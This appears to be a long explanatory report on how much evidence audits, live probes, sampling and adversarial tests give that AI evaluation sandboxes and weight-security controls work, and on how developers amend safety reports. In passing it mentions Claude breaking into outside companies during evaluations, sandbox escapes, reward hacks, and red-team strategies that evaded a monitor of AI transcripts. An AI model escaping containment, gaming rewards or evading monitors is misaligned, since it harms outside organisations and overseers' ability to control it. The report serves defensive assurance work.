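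Measurements from outside don't rely on companies' own answers. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues collected 258 externally visible features of organisations' networks. Some were symptoms of poor management, such as misconfigured name servers, and others were records of malicious traffic from the network. They trained a model on these features to forecast incidents and tested it against more than 1,000 reported incidents. It identified about 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others.

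If 1% of organisations have an incident in a given period, a program with these error rates flags about eleven unaffected organisations for each affected one, so its predictions are less useful for an individual organisation than the rates suggest. The result does show that visible configuration faults, together with signs of earlier compromise, help predict later breaches. But correcting a misconfigured name server might not have prevented any of them, because the fault may only be a sign that the network was neglected.

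### Cyber Essentials

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme is closer to a direct test of how much compliance protects an organisation. It certifies organisations that meet requirements in five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and protection against malicious software. At the basic level, an assessor reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests of the organisation's systems.

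*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) examined the networks of small and medium-sized businesses and assessed whether the controls in the Cyber Essentials scheme would stop attacks on a sample of 200 vulnerabilities, all exploitable over the internet with widely available tools. The controls wholly or partly mitigated nearly all of them. This is strong evidence about the design of the controls, but the assessment assumed that businesses had implemented them properly, so a firewall rule that existed only in a file would have counted the same as one that dropped packets.

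Insurance data come closer to measuring actual outcomes. The UK government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. But organisations choose whether to seek certification, and those that do are probably more careful in other ways. They may also differ in size and type of business, and a company can suffer an attack without making a claim. The figure is therefore better evidence that certified organisations are safer to insure than that certification itself reduces claims.

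Comparing the scheme's two levels would be more revealing. If organisations of similar size and sector had markedly fewer incidents under Cyber Essentials Plus than under the basic certificate, that would suggest that technical testing adds protection beyond the questionnaire. Careful organisations might still be more likely to choose the stricter level, so the researchers would also need to compare each organisation's incidents before and after it moved to Plus.

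Although these studies are confounded, they are evidence that audits are more than paperwork. Many attackers look for the easiest target, and audits are good at finding unpatched software, default passwords and services exposed by accident. In the 2026 incidents, Claude also broke into outside companies mostly by basic means, such as weak passwords and pages that required no login, which a routine audit at those companies might well have found first. The studies are less informative about an AI developer's evaluation sandbox, because Cyber Essentials is designed to stop common attacks from the internet, while a sandbox has to contain a capable model that is already inside and may spend more than 30 hours on a single run.

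## How far each result supports the claim

Studies of insured and certified companies compare averages, so a developer can't use them to decide how much to trust one passing result on its own evaluation cluster. That depends on how likely a pass is if the control works and how likely it is if the control fails.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the result was equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so it should not change anyone's confidence in the claim. A ratio well above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio close to 0 counts against it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for arguing that a system is fit for use, describes this comparison as an attractive way to weigh evidence.

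Suppose an assessor starts out 70% confident in the narrow claim that the network policy stops evaluation pods from connecting directly to outside servers. The rates below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them on live clusters. An audit passes 98% of working controls, but it also passes 60% of failing ones because many faults are in places it doesn't check. A live probe finds the connection blocked 99% of the time if the policy works and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

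In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such controls, 700 work and 300 do not. The audit passes 686 of the working controls and 180 of the others. Of the 866 that pass, 79% work. Of the 134 that fail the audit, only 14 work, or about 10%. The testers then probe the 866 that passed and find a block for about 679 of the working controls and 18 of the others, so 97% of the controls that pass both checks work.

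The same calculation is quicker with odds, which are the probability that the control works divided by the probability that it fails. At 70%, the odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33. Each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

| Result | Probability if the control works | Probability if it fails | Likelihood ratio | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit passes | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 70% to 79% |
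| Audit fails | 2% | 40% | 0.05 | 70% to 10% |
| Probe blocked, after an audit pass | 99% | 10% | 9.9 | 79% to 97% |
| Probe gets through, after an audit pass | 1% | 90% | 0.011 | 79% to 4% |

An audit failure divides the odds by 20, while a pass multiplies them by only 1.6.

The 10% figure deserves the most scrutiny because it assumes that the testers made a comparison run and checked why the probe was blocked. Without those steps, a missing program or an unrelated firewall could make many failing controls look effective. If half of the failing controls looked effective, a blocked probe would raise confidence from 79% to only 88%. The starting figure also matters, since a sceptic who began at 30% and accepted the original rates would end at 87% after both results.

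### Independence and repeated audits

Multiplying the two ratios treats the results as independent given the control's true state, so it assumes that failing controls that pass the audit are no more likely to block the probe than other failing controls. That assumption is often only roughly true. A webhook set to `Ignore` passes an audit of the policy and also refuses the look-alike image in production, so both checks miss the same fault. If the probe missed 40% of the failing controls that had passed the audit, instead of 10%, the final figure would be 90%, not 97%.

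Repeated passes of the same audit are far from independent, so they add little evidence that the control worked to begin with. If the audit passed because it read the stored policy while the network plugin ignored that policy, it will read the same policy tomorrow and pass again. Suppose 99% of the failing controls that passed once would pass a second time, as would every working control. The second pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, and confidence stays at 79%. Counting each nightly pass as new evidence would instead multiply the odds by 1.6 every night and raise confidence to 98% after six nights. A nightly audit is still useful for detecting drift.

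A different check adds more. Suppose a second audit reads the rules in the node's kernel and passes 98% of working controls, but only 30% of the failing ones that got past the first audit. A pass would then raise confidence from 79% to 93%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes formal measures that give a second piece of evidence more weight the more diverse or surprising it is relative to the first.

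Two tools can also share an error. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) used two programs to check recorded AI agent runs against the same 20 rules. The programs agreed on every rule in all 456 runs. Because both used the same interpretation of the rules, their agreement tested the code but not the interpretation. Agreement between two scanners built from the same CIS recommendation has the same limitation.

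### How many machines to test

The 97% figure applies to a control only where the testers probed it. Drawing conclusions about a whole fleet also requires testing a sample of machines, and the usual question is what the developer can claim if every machine in the sample passes.

Suppose a fraction *p* of a very large fleet is faulty. A randomly chosen machine passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

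> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The formula gives an upper bound of 4.95% for 59 machines and just over 5% for 58. A clean sample of 59 therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5%. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), an industrial standard for samples in which inspectors find no defects, uses the same formula and lists 4.87% for a sample of 60.

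The 95% confidence figure means that if 5% or more of the machines were faulty, a random sample of 59 would include at least one faulty machine at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that fewer than 5% are faulty, which would also depend on what the assessor believed beforehand.

A shortcut called the rule of three replaces the formula with 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 59 machines, it gives 5.1%. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, the testers need about 300 machines with no failures, and for 0.1% they need about 3,000.

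If one of the 59 fails, the formula no longer applies. Repairing that machine and counting it as a pass would defeat the purpose of the sample. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 93 machines for the same claim. OpenTURNS's *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks’ method*, the documentation of a statistics library, gives the same figure. For a security control, it is usually more useful to find out why the machine failed and search the fleet for the same cause.

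In a small fleet, each machine tested leaves fewer untested, so the required sample shrinks. With *D* faulty machines among *N*, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is:

> (*N* − *D*)/*N* × (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … , with *n* factors in all

The testers increase *n* until this falls to 5% or less. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a US national laboratory's guide to searching buildings for contamination, uses an equivalent formula. For several sizes of fleet, it gives:

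| Machines in the fleet | Faulty machines at 5% | Sample needed to find at least one of them | Sample needed if only one machine is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 60 | 3 | 38 | 57 |
| 100 | 5 | 45 | 95 |
| 400 | 20 | 55 | 380 |
| Very large | 5% | 59 | 95% of the fleet |

If there are only 20 machines, the testers may as well check them all. With 400 machines, the correction saves only four tests, and finding a single bad machine takes 380 tests.

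These samples assume that the check never misses a fault. ASTM's standard has a correction for checks that do, provided that the error rate is known. If a probe misses 10% of faulty machines, the testers need 66 clean results from a very large fleet instead of 59. If an audit misses 60%, they need 149. A larger sample won't help if the audit misses the same fault everywhere. For example, when the plugin on every node ignores network policies, an audit of the stored policy will pass on all 400 nodes.

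### Machines that fail together

The formulas also assume that one machine's result carries no information about the next. Machines built from the same image break this assumption, much as cows in one herd do. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the usual correction, the design effect:

> design effect = 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ

Here *b* is the number of animals, or machines, sampled from each group, and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 (no more alike than members of different groups) to 1 (identical). The sample size divided by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent results. Suppose testers check 60 nodes, ten from each of six images, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 60 results are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and if none fail, the testers can conclude only that the failure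 rate is below 24%. If every fault came from the image, ρ would be 1 and the sample would count as six results.

In Huang's example from AI agents, one rule held in all 456 recorded runs, but the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Treating every run as independent puts the upper limit on the rule's failure rate at 0.66%, while counting tasks instead puts it at 2.6%.

Testers can use the similarity between nodes by probing at least one node from every image, hardware type and network zone. They should still add a random sample, because engineers also change individual nodes by hand.

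*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows mathematically that if an assessor gives any credence to the idea that tests tend to succeed or fail together, a growing run of successes will eventually reduce the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is low. This is because an unbroken run can also come from tests that are too easy or that miss failures. After 300 clean nights, the testers should break the control on a spare node and see whether the probe reports it.

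### Why an attacker changes the arithmetic

Sampling figures describe faults that users meet by chance. If one node in 400 lacks the rule restricting outgoing connections, a container placed at random has a 0.25% chance of landing on it. But an attacker who can reach all 400 nodes can try each one until a connection succeeds. Even if a model can't choose its node, an evaluation service that places 1,000 containers at random has about a 92% chance of putting at least one on the faulty node. A claim that fewer than 5% of nodes are faulty would allow up to 19 faulty nodes, which may be tolerable for disk failures but not for a sandbox.

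A sample of machines provides no evidence about routes that nobody tried. The testers could probe direct connections on every node and still know nothing about the package service. They also cannot treat the five listed routes as a random sample of all routes, because they chose the ones they had thought of.

A blocked direct connection has a likelihood ratio of 9.9 for the claim that the policy stops direct connections. It is much weaker evidence for the broader claim that code in the container cannot exchange data with the outside. The main worry there is a hidden route, such as the one through OpenAI's package service, and a direct connection would usually fail even if such a route existed. If direct connections are blocked 99% of the time when there is no route out and 95% of the time when there is one, the ratio is 1.04, and a blocked connection raises confidence in the broader claim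 only from 70% to 71%.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but can never show that an arbitrary system is secure. Tests can still check a claim limited to one action, one set of machines and one time. A broad claim becomes more credible as skilled people try and fail to break the system, but no number of passed tests can prove it.

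Statistics from ordinary use aren't enough to show that security controls work either. Huang treats adversarial tests and normal operation as covering different distributions of situations, so applying results from one to the other requires a further argument. An opponent can also adapt to the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) counts the harmful events that occur after a system is certified, which are the events that matter if a model or an intruder waits for testing to end.

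An adversarial test looks for hidden routes directly, but the strength of its evidence depends on the testers. If a team would find an existing route 60% of the time, and never reports one that isn't there, a failed attack has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.4, or 2.5. That raises a 70% probability that the claim is true to 85%. The 60% is a guess unless someone measures it. A developer can measure it by hiding a few known gaps in a copy of the cluster and counting how many the team finds, although gaps the developer can invent may be easier to find than those it has overlooked.

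### Choosing the evidence

More testing always costs something, so whether to do it should depend on what it would prevent. In a review of ways to show that cattle are free from a disease, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe a method for choosing the testing programme with the lowest total cost. The total is the cost of testing plus the expected cost of error, which is the probability of missing an infection times the harm that infection would do.

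In the illustrative example, 21% of the controls that pass the audit are failing. After the probe, 2% of them are both failing and undetected. If a failure would cost $1 million, the probe reduces the expected loss per control from about $208,000 to $21,000, assuming that engineers repair what it finds. A probe that costs $500 in staff time is worth running whenever a failure would cost more than about $2,700. This calculation is less useful for stolen model weights or harm to outsiders, where the loss may be irreversible and a determined opponent makes exploitation much more likely. In those cases, the severity of the possible harm should determine the minimum evidence required that a control works.

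*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, grades a safeguard as present, designed, observed or verified. "Observed" requires measured effectiveness that meets thresholds set in advance, and "verified" requires an independent party to have checked that evidence. A control that supports a high-consequence claim must reach "observed" and should reach "verified". A configuration audit alone can establish that the control is present and contribute to a review of its design, but it can't qualify the control as "observed".

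The rule for the evaluation cluster can follow four questions:

1. How bad would a failure be? An audit may be enough if the harm is small or easy to reverse. If a failure could expose weights or let a model reach outside systems, the developer needs at least a live probe.
2. Does the control depend on other parts? An audit is strongest when it reads the value that the kernel or program directly applies. If a plugin, policy engine or second rule set decides the outcome, the testers need a probe of the whole chain.
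3. Can an opponent choose the route? If the claim covers every way out and the code inside may search for one, only an adversarial test addresses the routes that nobody listed. It should follow the audit and the probes, which find the ordinary faults more cheaply.
4. How often does the system change? This decides when to repeat the check.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that a change breaks a working control and nobody notices. Confidence of 97% then falls below 79%, the level after the audit alone, in about 11 weeks, and below the original 70% in about 17 weeks. NIST's *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* recommends assessing controls more frequently if they change often, protect high-impact systems or perform critical functions, and assessing them again after an incident or a significant change. *Compute-Bounded Security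 Assurance* (2026) similarly treats any change to the model, prompt or serving system as a new configuration to evaluate.

| Claim | Harm if it is false | What it depends on | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users cannot read kernel messages through `dmesg` | An intruder learns details that may help an attack | The running kernel | Audit of the running value, repeated nightly |
| Only images from approved registries can start | An outsider's code runs beside the model | The policy engine, its rules and its failure setting | Audit, code tests and a nightly dry run, plus a test on a copy with the engine stopped |
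| Evaluation pods cannot connect directly to outside servers | A model reaches other organisations' systems | The plugin, the pods' labels and each node's rules | Audit of every node, and a probe with a comparison run in every node group after each change |
| Code in evaluation containers cannot exchange data with the outside by any route | As above, through a route that nobody listed | Every service within the container's reach | All the checks on direct connections, probes of the other routes, and an adversarial test after each redesign and for each more capable model |

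The cost of testing should affect where and how often the tests run, but it doesn't make passing an audit stronger evidence that a control works. If the developer can't run an adversarial test of the whole sandbox, it can cut off the container's access to services until few enough routes remain to test. Otherwise, it should claim only that direct connections are blocked, which its probes support.

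## Which safety reports cover security and how they are amended

A developer may have evidence only that direct connections are blocked, yet have already published a broader claim. That claim will usually be in a safety report, a published or filed account of a system's risks and the safeguards the developer relies on. There are several kinds of safety report, and some have little to do with infrastructure.

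### Types of safety report

The most common type of safety report is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model. It mainly covers what the model can do, how it behaved in tests and what limits the developer has put on its use. It usually covers security only briefly, perhaps because the same clusters train and serve many models.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must describe the safeguards in place, including security, "along with discussion of their effectiveness". Anthropic published the first report in February 2026 and the second in August.

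OpenAI reports on its models in system cards under its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of the framework also provides for Safeguards Reports, in which staff explain to an internal advisory group how the safeguards reduce a risk and present evidence that they work. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind publishes reports that compare a model's test results with capability thresholds. The framework recommends a level of security for the model's weights at each threshold, but the reports mostly cover whether the model has reached a threshold.

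The Safety and Security Model Report belongs to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The developer sends the report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

A finding about a shared evaluation cluster affects every model tested there, so it fits better in a company-wide report than in one model's system card. A finding about a coding product's sandbox belongs in that product's card.

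### The evidence in recent reports

Published statements about security controls can come with a recorded configuration, a test result or an outside reviewer's findings, but most are bare assertions.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, lists ten notable controls that protect model weights. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, so that copying several terabytes of weights would take longer and be easier to notice. The public text doesn't give the limit, so a reader can't tell whether copying a terabyte would take minutes or days. Anthropic also writes that it has "attempted to broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2 and two international standards. An accountant's Type 2 opinion covering these ten controls would be much stronger evidence than this statement.

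The update is more candid about sandboxes, which "may sometimes be misconfigured in a way that could allow escapes". It also describes automatic tests of new infrastructure code. If two nodes should not be able to send each other traffic, a test checks that they can't. This is the right kind of check, but the update doesn't report how many of these tests there are, how often they fail or whether anyone does a comparison run.

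The same document has far better evidence about monitoring. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that reviews transcripts of Anthropic's internal AI use. Of ten medium-effort attack strategies, five largely failed to evade an early version of the monitor, and 7.5 largely failed to evade the later version. The best strategy evaded both versions almost every time, and that result alone is better evidence about the monitor than the list of ten controls is about the security of the weights.

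The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on weight security and sandboxing, and an appendix on weight security. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of all 186 pages, the appendix lists ten controls and redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

Later that month, in its post on security improvements, Anthropic wrote that it had set its computing clusters "to block all outbound traffic by default". An auditor could check this claim against the clusters' configuration, but the post doesn't name the clusters or the exceptions.

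| Statement | Where it appears | Evidence in the public text |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits slow the copying of weights | April update | Assertion |
| Ten controls protect the weights | August Risk Report | Assertion, with six caveats redacted |
| Clusters block outgoing traffic by default | August post | Assertion about a configuration |
| Automatic tests check that separated nodes cannot communicate | April update | Description of a test, without results |
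| Monitoring catches most attack strategies | April update | Test by an outsider, with failures reported |

Outside review can cast doubt on a report's conclusions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined one part of the February report with access to non-public material and concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." That part was not about security controls, and Anthropic's policy rarely requires such a review. The company must get one if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the Trust had not asked. The policy also provides for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether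 Anthropic followed the policy's procedures.

### What the rules require

The EU Code has the most demanding requirements. A developer that signs it must define a security goal that names the attackers its security measures are meant to stop. The Model Report must describe those measures and explain how they meet the goal. Anthropic's April list would provide part of the description, and the update names the attackers it covers, which include most criminals and corporate spies but not nation states or sophisticated insiders. However, the update doesn't explain how the ten controls stop those attackers. The Code's appendix on security assurance adds security reviews and red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, and the Model Report should include any available reports by outside security reviewers. A sample framework that METR (2025) released into the public domain has separate headings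 for security mitigations and mitigation effectiveness, which makes it harder to list mitigations without addressing whether they work.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less demanding. A large developer of frontier models must publish a framework that covers a list of subjects, including the cybersecurity of unreleased model weights and the use of third parties to assess whether its safeguards are effective. For both of these, the developer only has to describe its approach. It must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, with each new model. The law doesn't require test results for security controls or an independent audit.

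SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that published "our evaluation sandboxes have no internet access" on the basis of a design document would have a weaker defense than one with dated probe results from every node group. The developer may redact details for security, but it has to describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

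New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

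| Rule | Security content | Is a description enough? | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The security goal, the measures and how they meet the goal | No, the developer must also explain why the measures are sufficient | Outside reviews count as evidence, but the Code sets no annual audit |
| California's SB 53 | The approach to protecting unreleased weights | Yes, if it is not misleading | None |
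| New York's RAISE Act | Cybersecurity, as part of the published framework | Yes | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A published framework | Until the audits begin | Every year from 2028 |

The value of the Illinois audits will depend on what the auditors examine. If a developer's framework requires a network policy and the cluster has one, an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed the framework could pass the cluster even if its network plugin doesn't enforce the policy.

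The EU Code and SB 53 also differ on updates. Under the EU Code, a developer must update its Model Report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must do so at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each updated report must have a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. Under SB 53, a developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. But SB 53 ties the transparency report to a model's release and has no general requirement to amend it if a control fails later, though repeating the report's claim about that control could then be misleading.

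### How developers amend reports

OpenAI often publishes addenda to its system cards, most of which extend a card to a new model version or product. The 2025 addendum for GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5, describes the product's sandbox and configurable network access. Another 2025 addendum, on sensitive conversations, is closer to what a security team needs because it compares safety results for the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model and leaves the original card unchanged.

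Anthropic made dated corrections to its April update three days after publishing it. The original account of an attack on its training monitors was too broad, because the testers had attacked "one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system", according to the changelog. That component caught about 90% of the reward hacks (ways of gaming a task's scoring) that the testers tried, but this is weaker evidence about the full system than readers of the first version would have thought. The changelog doesn't reproduce the old wording, so readers can only see what changed by finding Anthropic's original file and comparing the two.

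The April update was an interim document, published between two Risk Reports. Anthropic's policy requires an interim analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Both triggers concern the model, so neither would apply if testers found that half the evaluation nodes could reach the internet. Under the policy, Anthropic generally reports changes to its safeguards and lapses in them in the next Risk Report, which may be six months away.

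That delay can leave a published report incomplete for a long time. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to block biological-weapons content had been off for one group of contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have caught. The February Risk Report came out during that period, and someone who reads only that edition won't learn that the filters were off.

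Incident reports can go out of date faster. In July, Anthropic wrote about three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations and said that "the earliest incidents date to April". In August, it found a fourth incident, from January.

Companies normally replace a policy in full, and a small edit can change what a security claim means. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its scaling policy that listed which attackers its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. That month, Anthropic also announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections, with more than 100 security controls. A reader relying on the older footnote would have taken the announcement as a broader promise than it was. Anthropic keeps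 earlier versions of the policy online and provides a marked-up copy showing the May 2025 changes, so a careful reader can find the edit.

### Addendum, revised edition or safety case

Suppose a developer states in a report published in March that its evaluation containers cannot reach the internet, and testers find a route through the package service in June. The developer can publish an addendum, issue a revised report, or update a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

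An addendum leaves the March claim in place and adds the June finding with its own date. A customer or regulator who relied on the claim in April can see what the developer had promised and when it learned of the fault. An addendum is also quick to write, because nobody has to reopen the rest of the report. By the fifth or sixth addendum, though, a reader has to piece together the current claim from several documents. Someone who downloads only the original may miss all of them, so the developer should link to every addendum from the report's first page.

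A revised edition is easier to read as a whole, but it can hide the original mistake. If the June edition replaces "cannot reach the internet" with "cannot connect directly to outside servers", the correction looks like a slight improvement in wording. A specific entry in the EU Code's changelog reduces this risk, and so does keeping the old edition online. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of the company's former safety goals, prints the original wording of each goal, with the date, above a later note on what happened. A developer could treat security claims the same way.

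Any edition needs a cutoff date for its evidence as well as a publication date. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) relied largely on evidence up to 20 August, when it finished the draft it sent to reviewers, and made some edits afterwards. A probe run in September would have been outside that evidence even if it was run before publication.

A safety case makes it easier to see what a new result affects. Anthropic's August Risk Report is already partly in this form, with eight numbered claims about misaligned models, some divided into narrower ones. In a continuously maintained case, each claim would link to its evidence. The failed probe in June would remove the support for "no route out through shared services", and the developer could see the same day which broader claims depended on it. The developer could also set evidence to expire, so that a probe from before the last network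 change no longer counted.

Keeping such a case current takes constant work. Most of it would have to stay inside the company because it would contain details that help attackers. A document that changes every day is also hard for outsiders to cite or review. Unless the developer saves dated copies, the daily changes can erase even more of the record of old claims than a revised edition does.

For the package-service route, the most practical course is to correct the internal safety case immediately, publish an addendum as soon as doing so won't help an attacker, and include the corrected claim in the next full edition. The March report should stay online, marked as amended. If the developer has signed the EU Code and the finding undermines its case for accepting the risk, it must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report.

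## How to write the audit addendum

An addendum should let someone who has only it and the original report work out which sentence has changed, what evidence changed it, and what the developer now claims. Two or three pages are usually enough, in this order:

1. The report, its version and the exact sentence affected.
2. The systems covered, with the dates of the tests, the number of machines and the digests of the images they ran.
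3. Who did the testing, who paid them, and whether they built or run the system.
4. For each control, the claim, the type of evidence, the expected result, the actual result and the comparison run.
5. The exceptions in force during the tests.
6. What nobody tested.
7. For each fault, the remedy, its owner and the date it is due.
8. The effect on the report's conclusion, which is unchanged, narrowed, suspended or withdrawn.

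The addendum should quote the affected sentence. Readers can't tell which claim to stop relying on from an announcement that a developer has "updated its approach to sandboxing". The writer should also search the report for repeats of the claim, because the summary often restates claims from the security section in shorter and stronger words.

Some testers are more independent than others. The engineer who wrote the network policy is its least independent tester, and a colleague from another team is somewhat more independent. An outside firm may be free to report its results but have no say in what it tests, so the addendum should state who set the scope. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for certifying cloud services. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires providers to pass on an assessor's results without changing their meaning, and requires assessors to summarise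 any failures and areas of dispute. Both rules would suit an addendum.

The four possible effects on a conclusion need fixed meanings. A conclusion is unchanged if the evidence still supports it as written. A developer narrows a conclusion by publishing a more limited claim that the evidence supports, suspends it by not relying on it until a named test has passed, and withdraws it if it is false and no more limited version is worth keeping.

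The testers shouldn't choose among these on their own, because the conclusion may rest on evidence they haven't seen. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, a set of rules for a pilot scheme, barred assessors from recommending whether a service should pass and left that decision to FedRAMP. In an addendum, the people who wrote the report can decide, but they will usually prefer "narrowed" to "withdrawn", so testers should be able to state any disagreement in the published text.

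### A result scale

Each claim gets one of five results:

| Result | When to use it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The required setting or mechanism is missing | Whether something else blocks the action |
| Configured but untested | An audit found the setting, but nobody has a valid result from attempting the action on the deployed system | Whether the control blocks anything |
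| Blocked in a live probe | The attempt failed on the deployed system and succeeded in the comparison run | Whether a different attempt would get through |
| Withstood adversarial testing | Skilled testers tried to defeat the control, within a stated time and scope, and failed | Whether a better or more patient attacker would succeed |
| Defeated | Someone got past the control in a probe, an adversarial test or a real incident | Who else knows the way |

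Each result applies to one claim about a control, so the same network policy can be "blocked in a live probe" for direct connections over IPv4 and "configured but untested" for IPv6.

Neither passing code tests nor a probe whose comparison run also failed can move a control beyond "configured but untested", though the addendum can mention them. For an alarm, "reported in time" replaces "blocked", and a late or missing alert counts as "defeated".

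Results often differ between machines. If 38 hosts refuse a connection and two allow it, the addendum should give both counts and label the two hosts separately. An average would hide those two hosts, even though an attacker needs only one host that allows the connection.

### "Verified" and "compliant"

Readers can't tell from "verified" or "validated" whether a result belongs on the second line of the scale or below it. Under FedRAMP's rules, a provider verifies a firewall by confirming that its rules are in place, and validates it by confirming that it blocks traffic. In the R-BED framework, "verified" is the top grade and requires an independent check of measured effectiveness. "We verified the firewall" could mean that someone read its rules or that outsiders checked evidence that it works.

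"Compliant" means that a system meets a list of requirements, so the term's value depends on what the list requires. If a rule says only that every namespace must have a network policy, a cluster can comply even when its network plugin doesn't enforce network policies. People also tend to call a whole system compliant when someone has checked only part of it, as when a supplier checks an image and a customer describes the running service as compliant.

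Three typical sentences show what a writer can do instead. The facts in the middle column are invented:

| Misleading sentence | What had happened | Accurate sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "We have verified that our evaluation sandboxes have no internet access." | An engineer listed the network policies | "On 3 June, an audit found a network policy covering the evaluation pods in cluster A. Nobody has tested whether it blocks connections." |
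| "Our infrastructure is fully compliant with the CIS Benchmark." | A tool returned no failures on the worker nodes, and nobody did the manual checks | "On 3 June, kube-bench found no failures on 40 worker nodes against version 1.12 of the CIS Kubernetes Benchmark. We have not done the 21 manual checks or audited the control plane." |
| "Independent experts tested our security and found no significant issues." | A paid firm spent a week on one cluster and did not look at weight storage | "Two testers from a firm we paid spent five days trying to get data out of the evaluation containers in cluster A, and failed. They did not test the systems that store model weights." |

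The accurate sentences are longer and may not fit in a summary. The writer can still replace "we verified" with "an audit found" or "testers failed to", which are about as short, so that the reader at least knows which kind of evidence to look for.

### NIST's forms and OSCAL

A developer can base the addendum on two documents from the assessment step of NIST's Risk Management Framework. The assessment report records what the assessors found, and the plan of action and milestones tracks what the organisation will do about it. The addendum combines a short version of each and adds the effect on a published claim, which neither document was designed to record.

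According to *Continuous Proactive Security with OSCAL* (Iorga, 2025), an entry in the plan of action has an identifier, the controls affected, details of the weakness, the observations and evidence behind it, and the status of the risk. The identifier is easy to overlook, but without one, readers can't tell whether "a fault in the package store" in September is the fault from June or a new one.

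OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is NIST's machine-readable format for such documents. NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* describes the part of the format that holds assessment results, and OSCAL Foundation's *Model Reference Documentation* lists the fields in version 1.2.2. Most of an addendum fits into them:

| Part of the addendum | Place in OSCAL |
|---|---|
| Machines, components and users covered | Assessment subject |
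| Testers, tools and rules of engagement | Assessment assets |
| Start and end of each test | Assessment log |
| Actual result and its evidence | Observation, with its method, the time of collection and an expiry time |
| Judgement on the claim | Finding |
| Fault and deadline for the repair | Risk, with a status and a resolution deadline |

According to NIST's *Assessment Results Model v1.2.2 XML Format Index*, observations and risks also include the actor that originated them, so a reader can trace each one to its source.

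An assessor who follows NIST's broad use of "test" will enter the same value in OSCAL's method field for a configuration scan and a live probe, so the writer should put "configuration audit", "code test", "live probe" or "adversarial test" in the text of each observation. OSCAL also has no dedicated field for identifying which sentence in a safety report a finding affects, so the published addendum remains the main document and the OSCAL file accompanies it.

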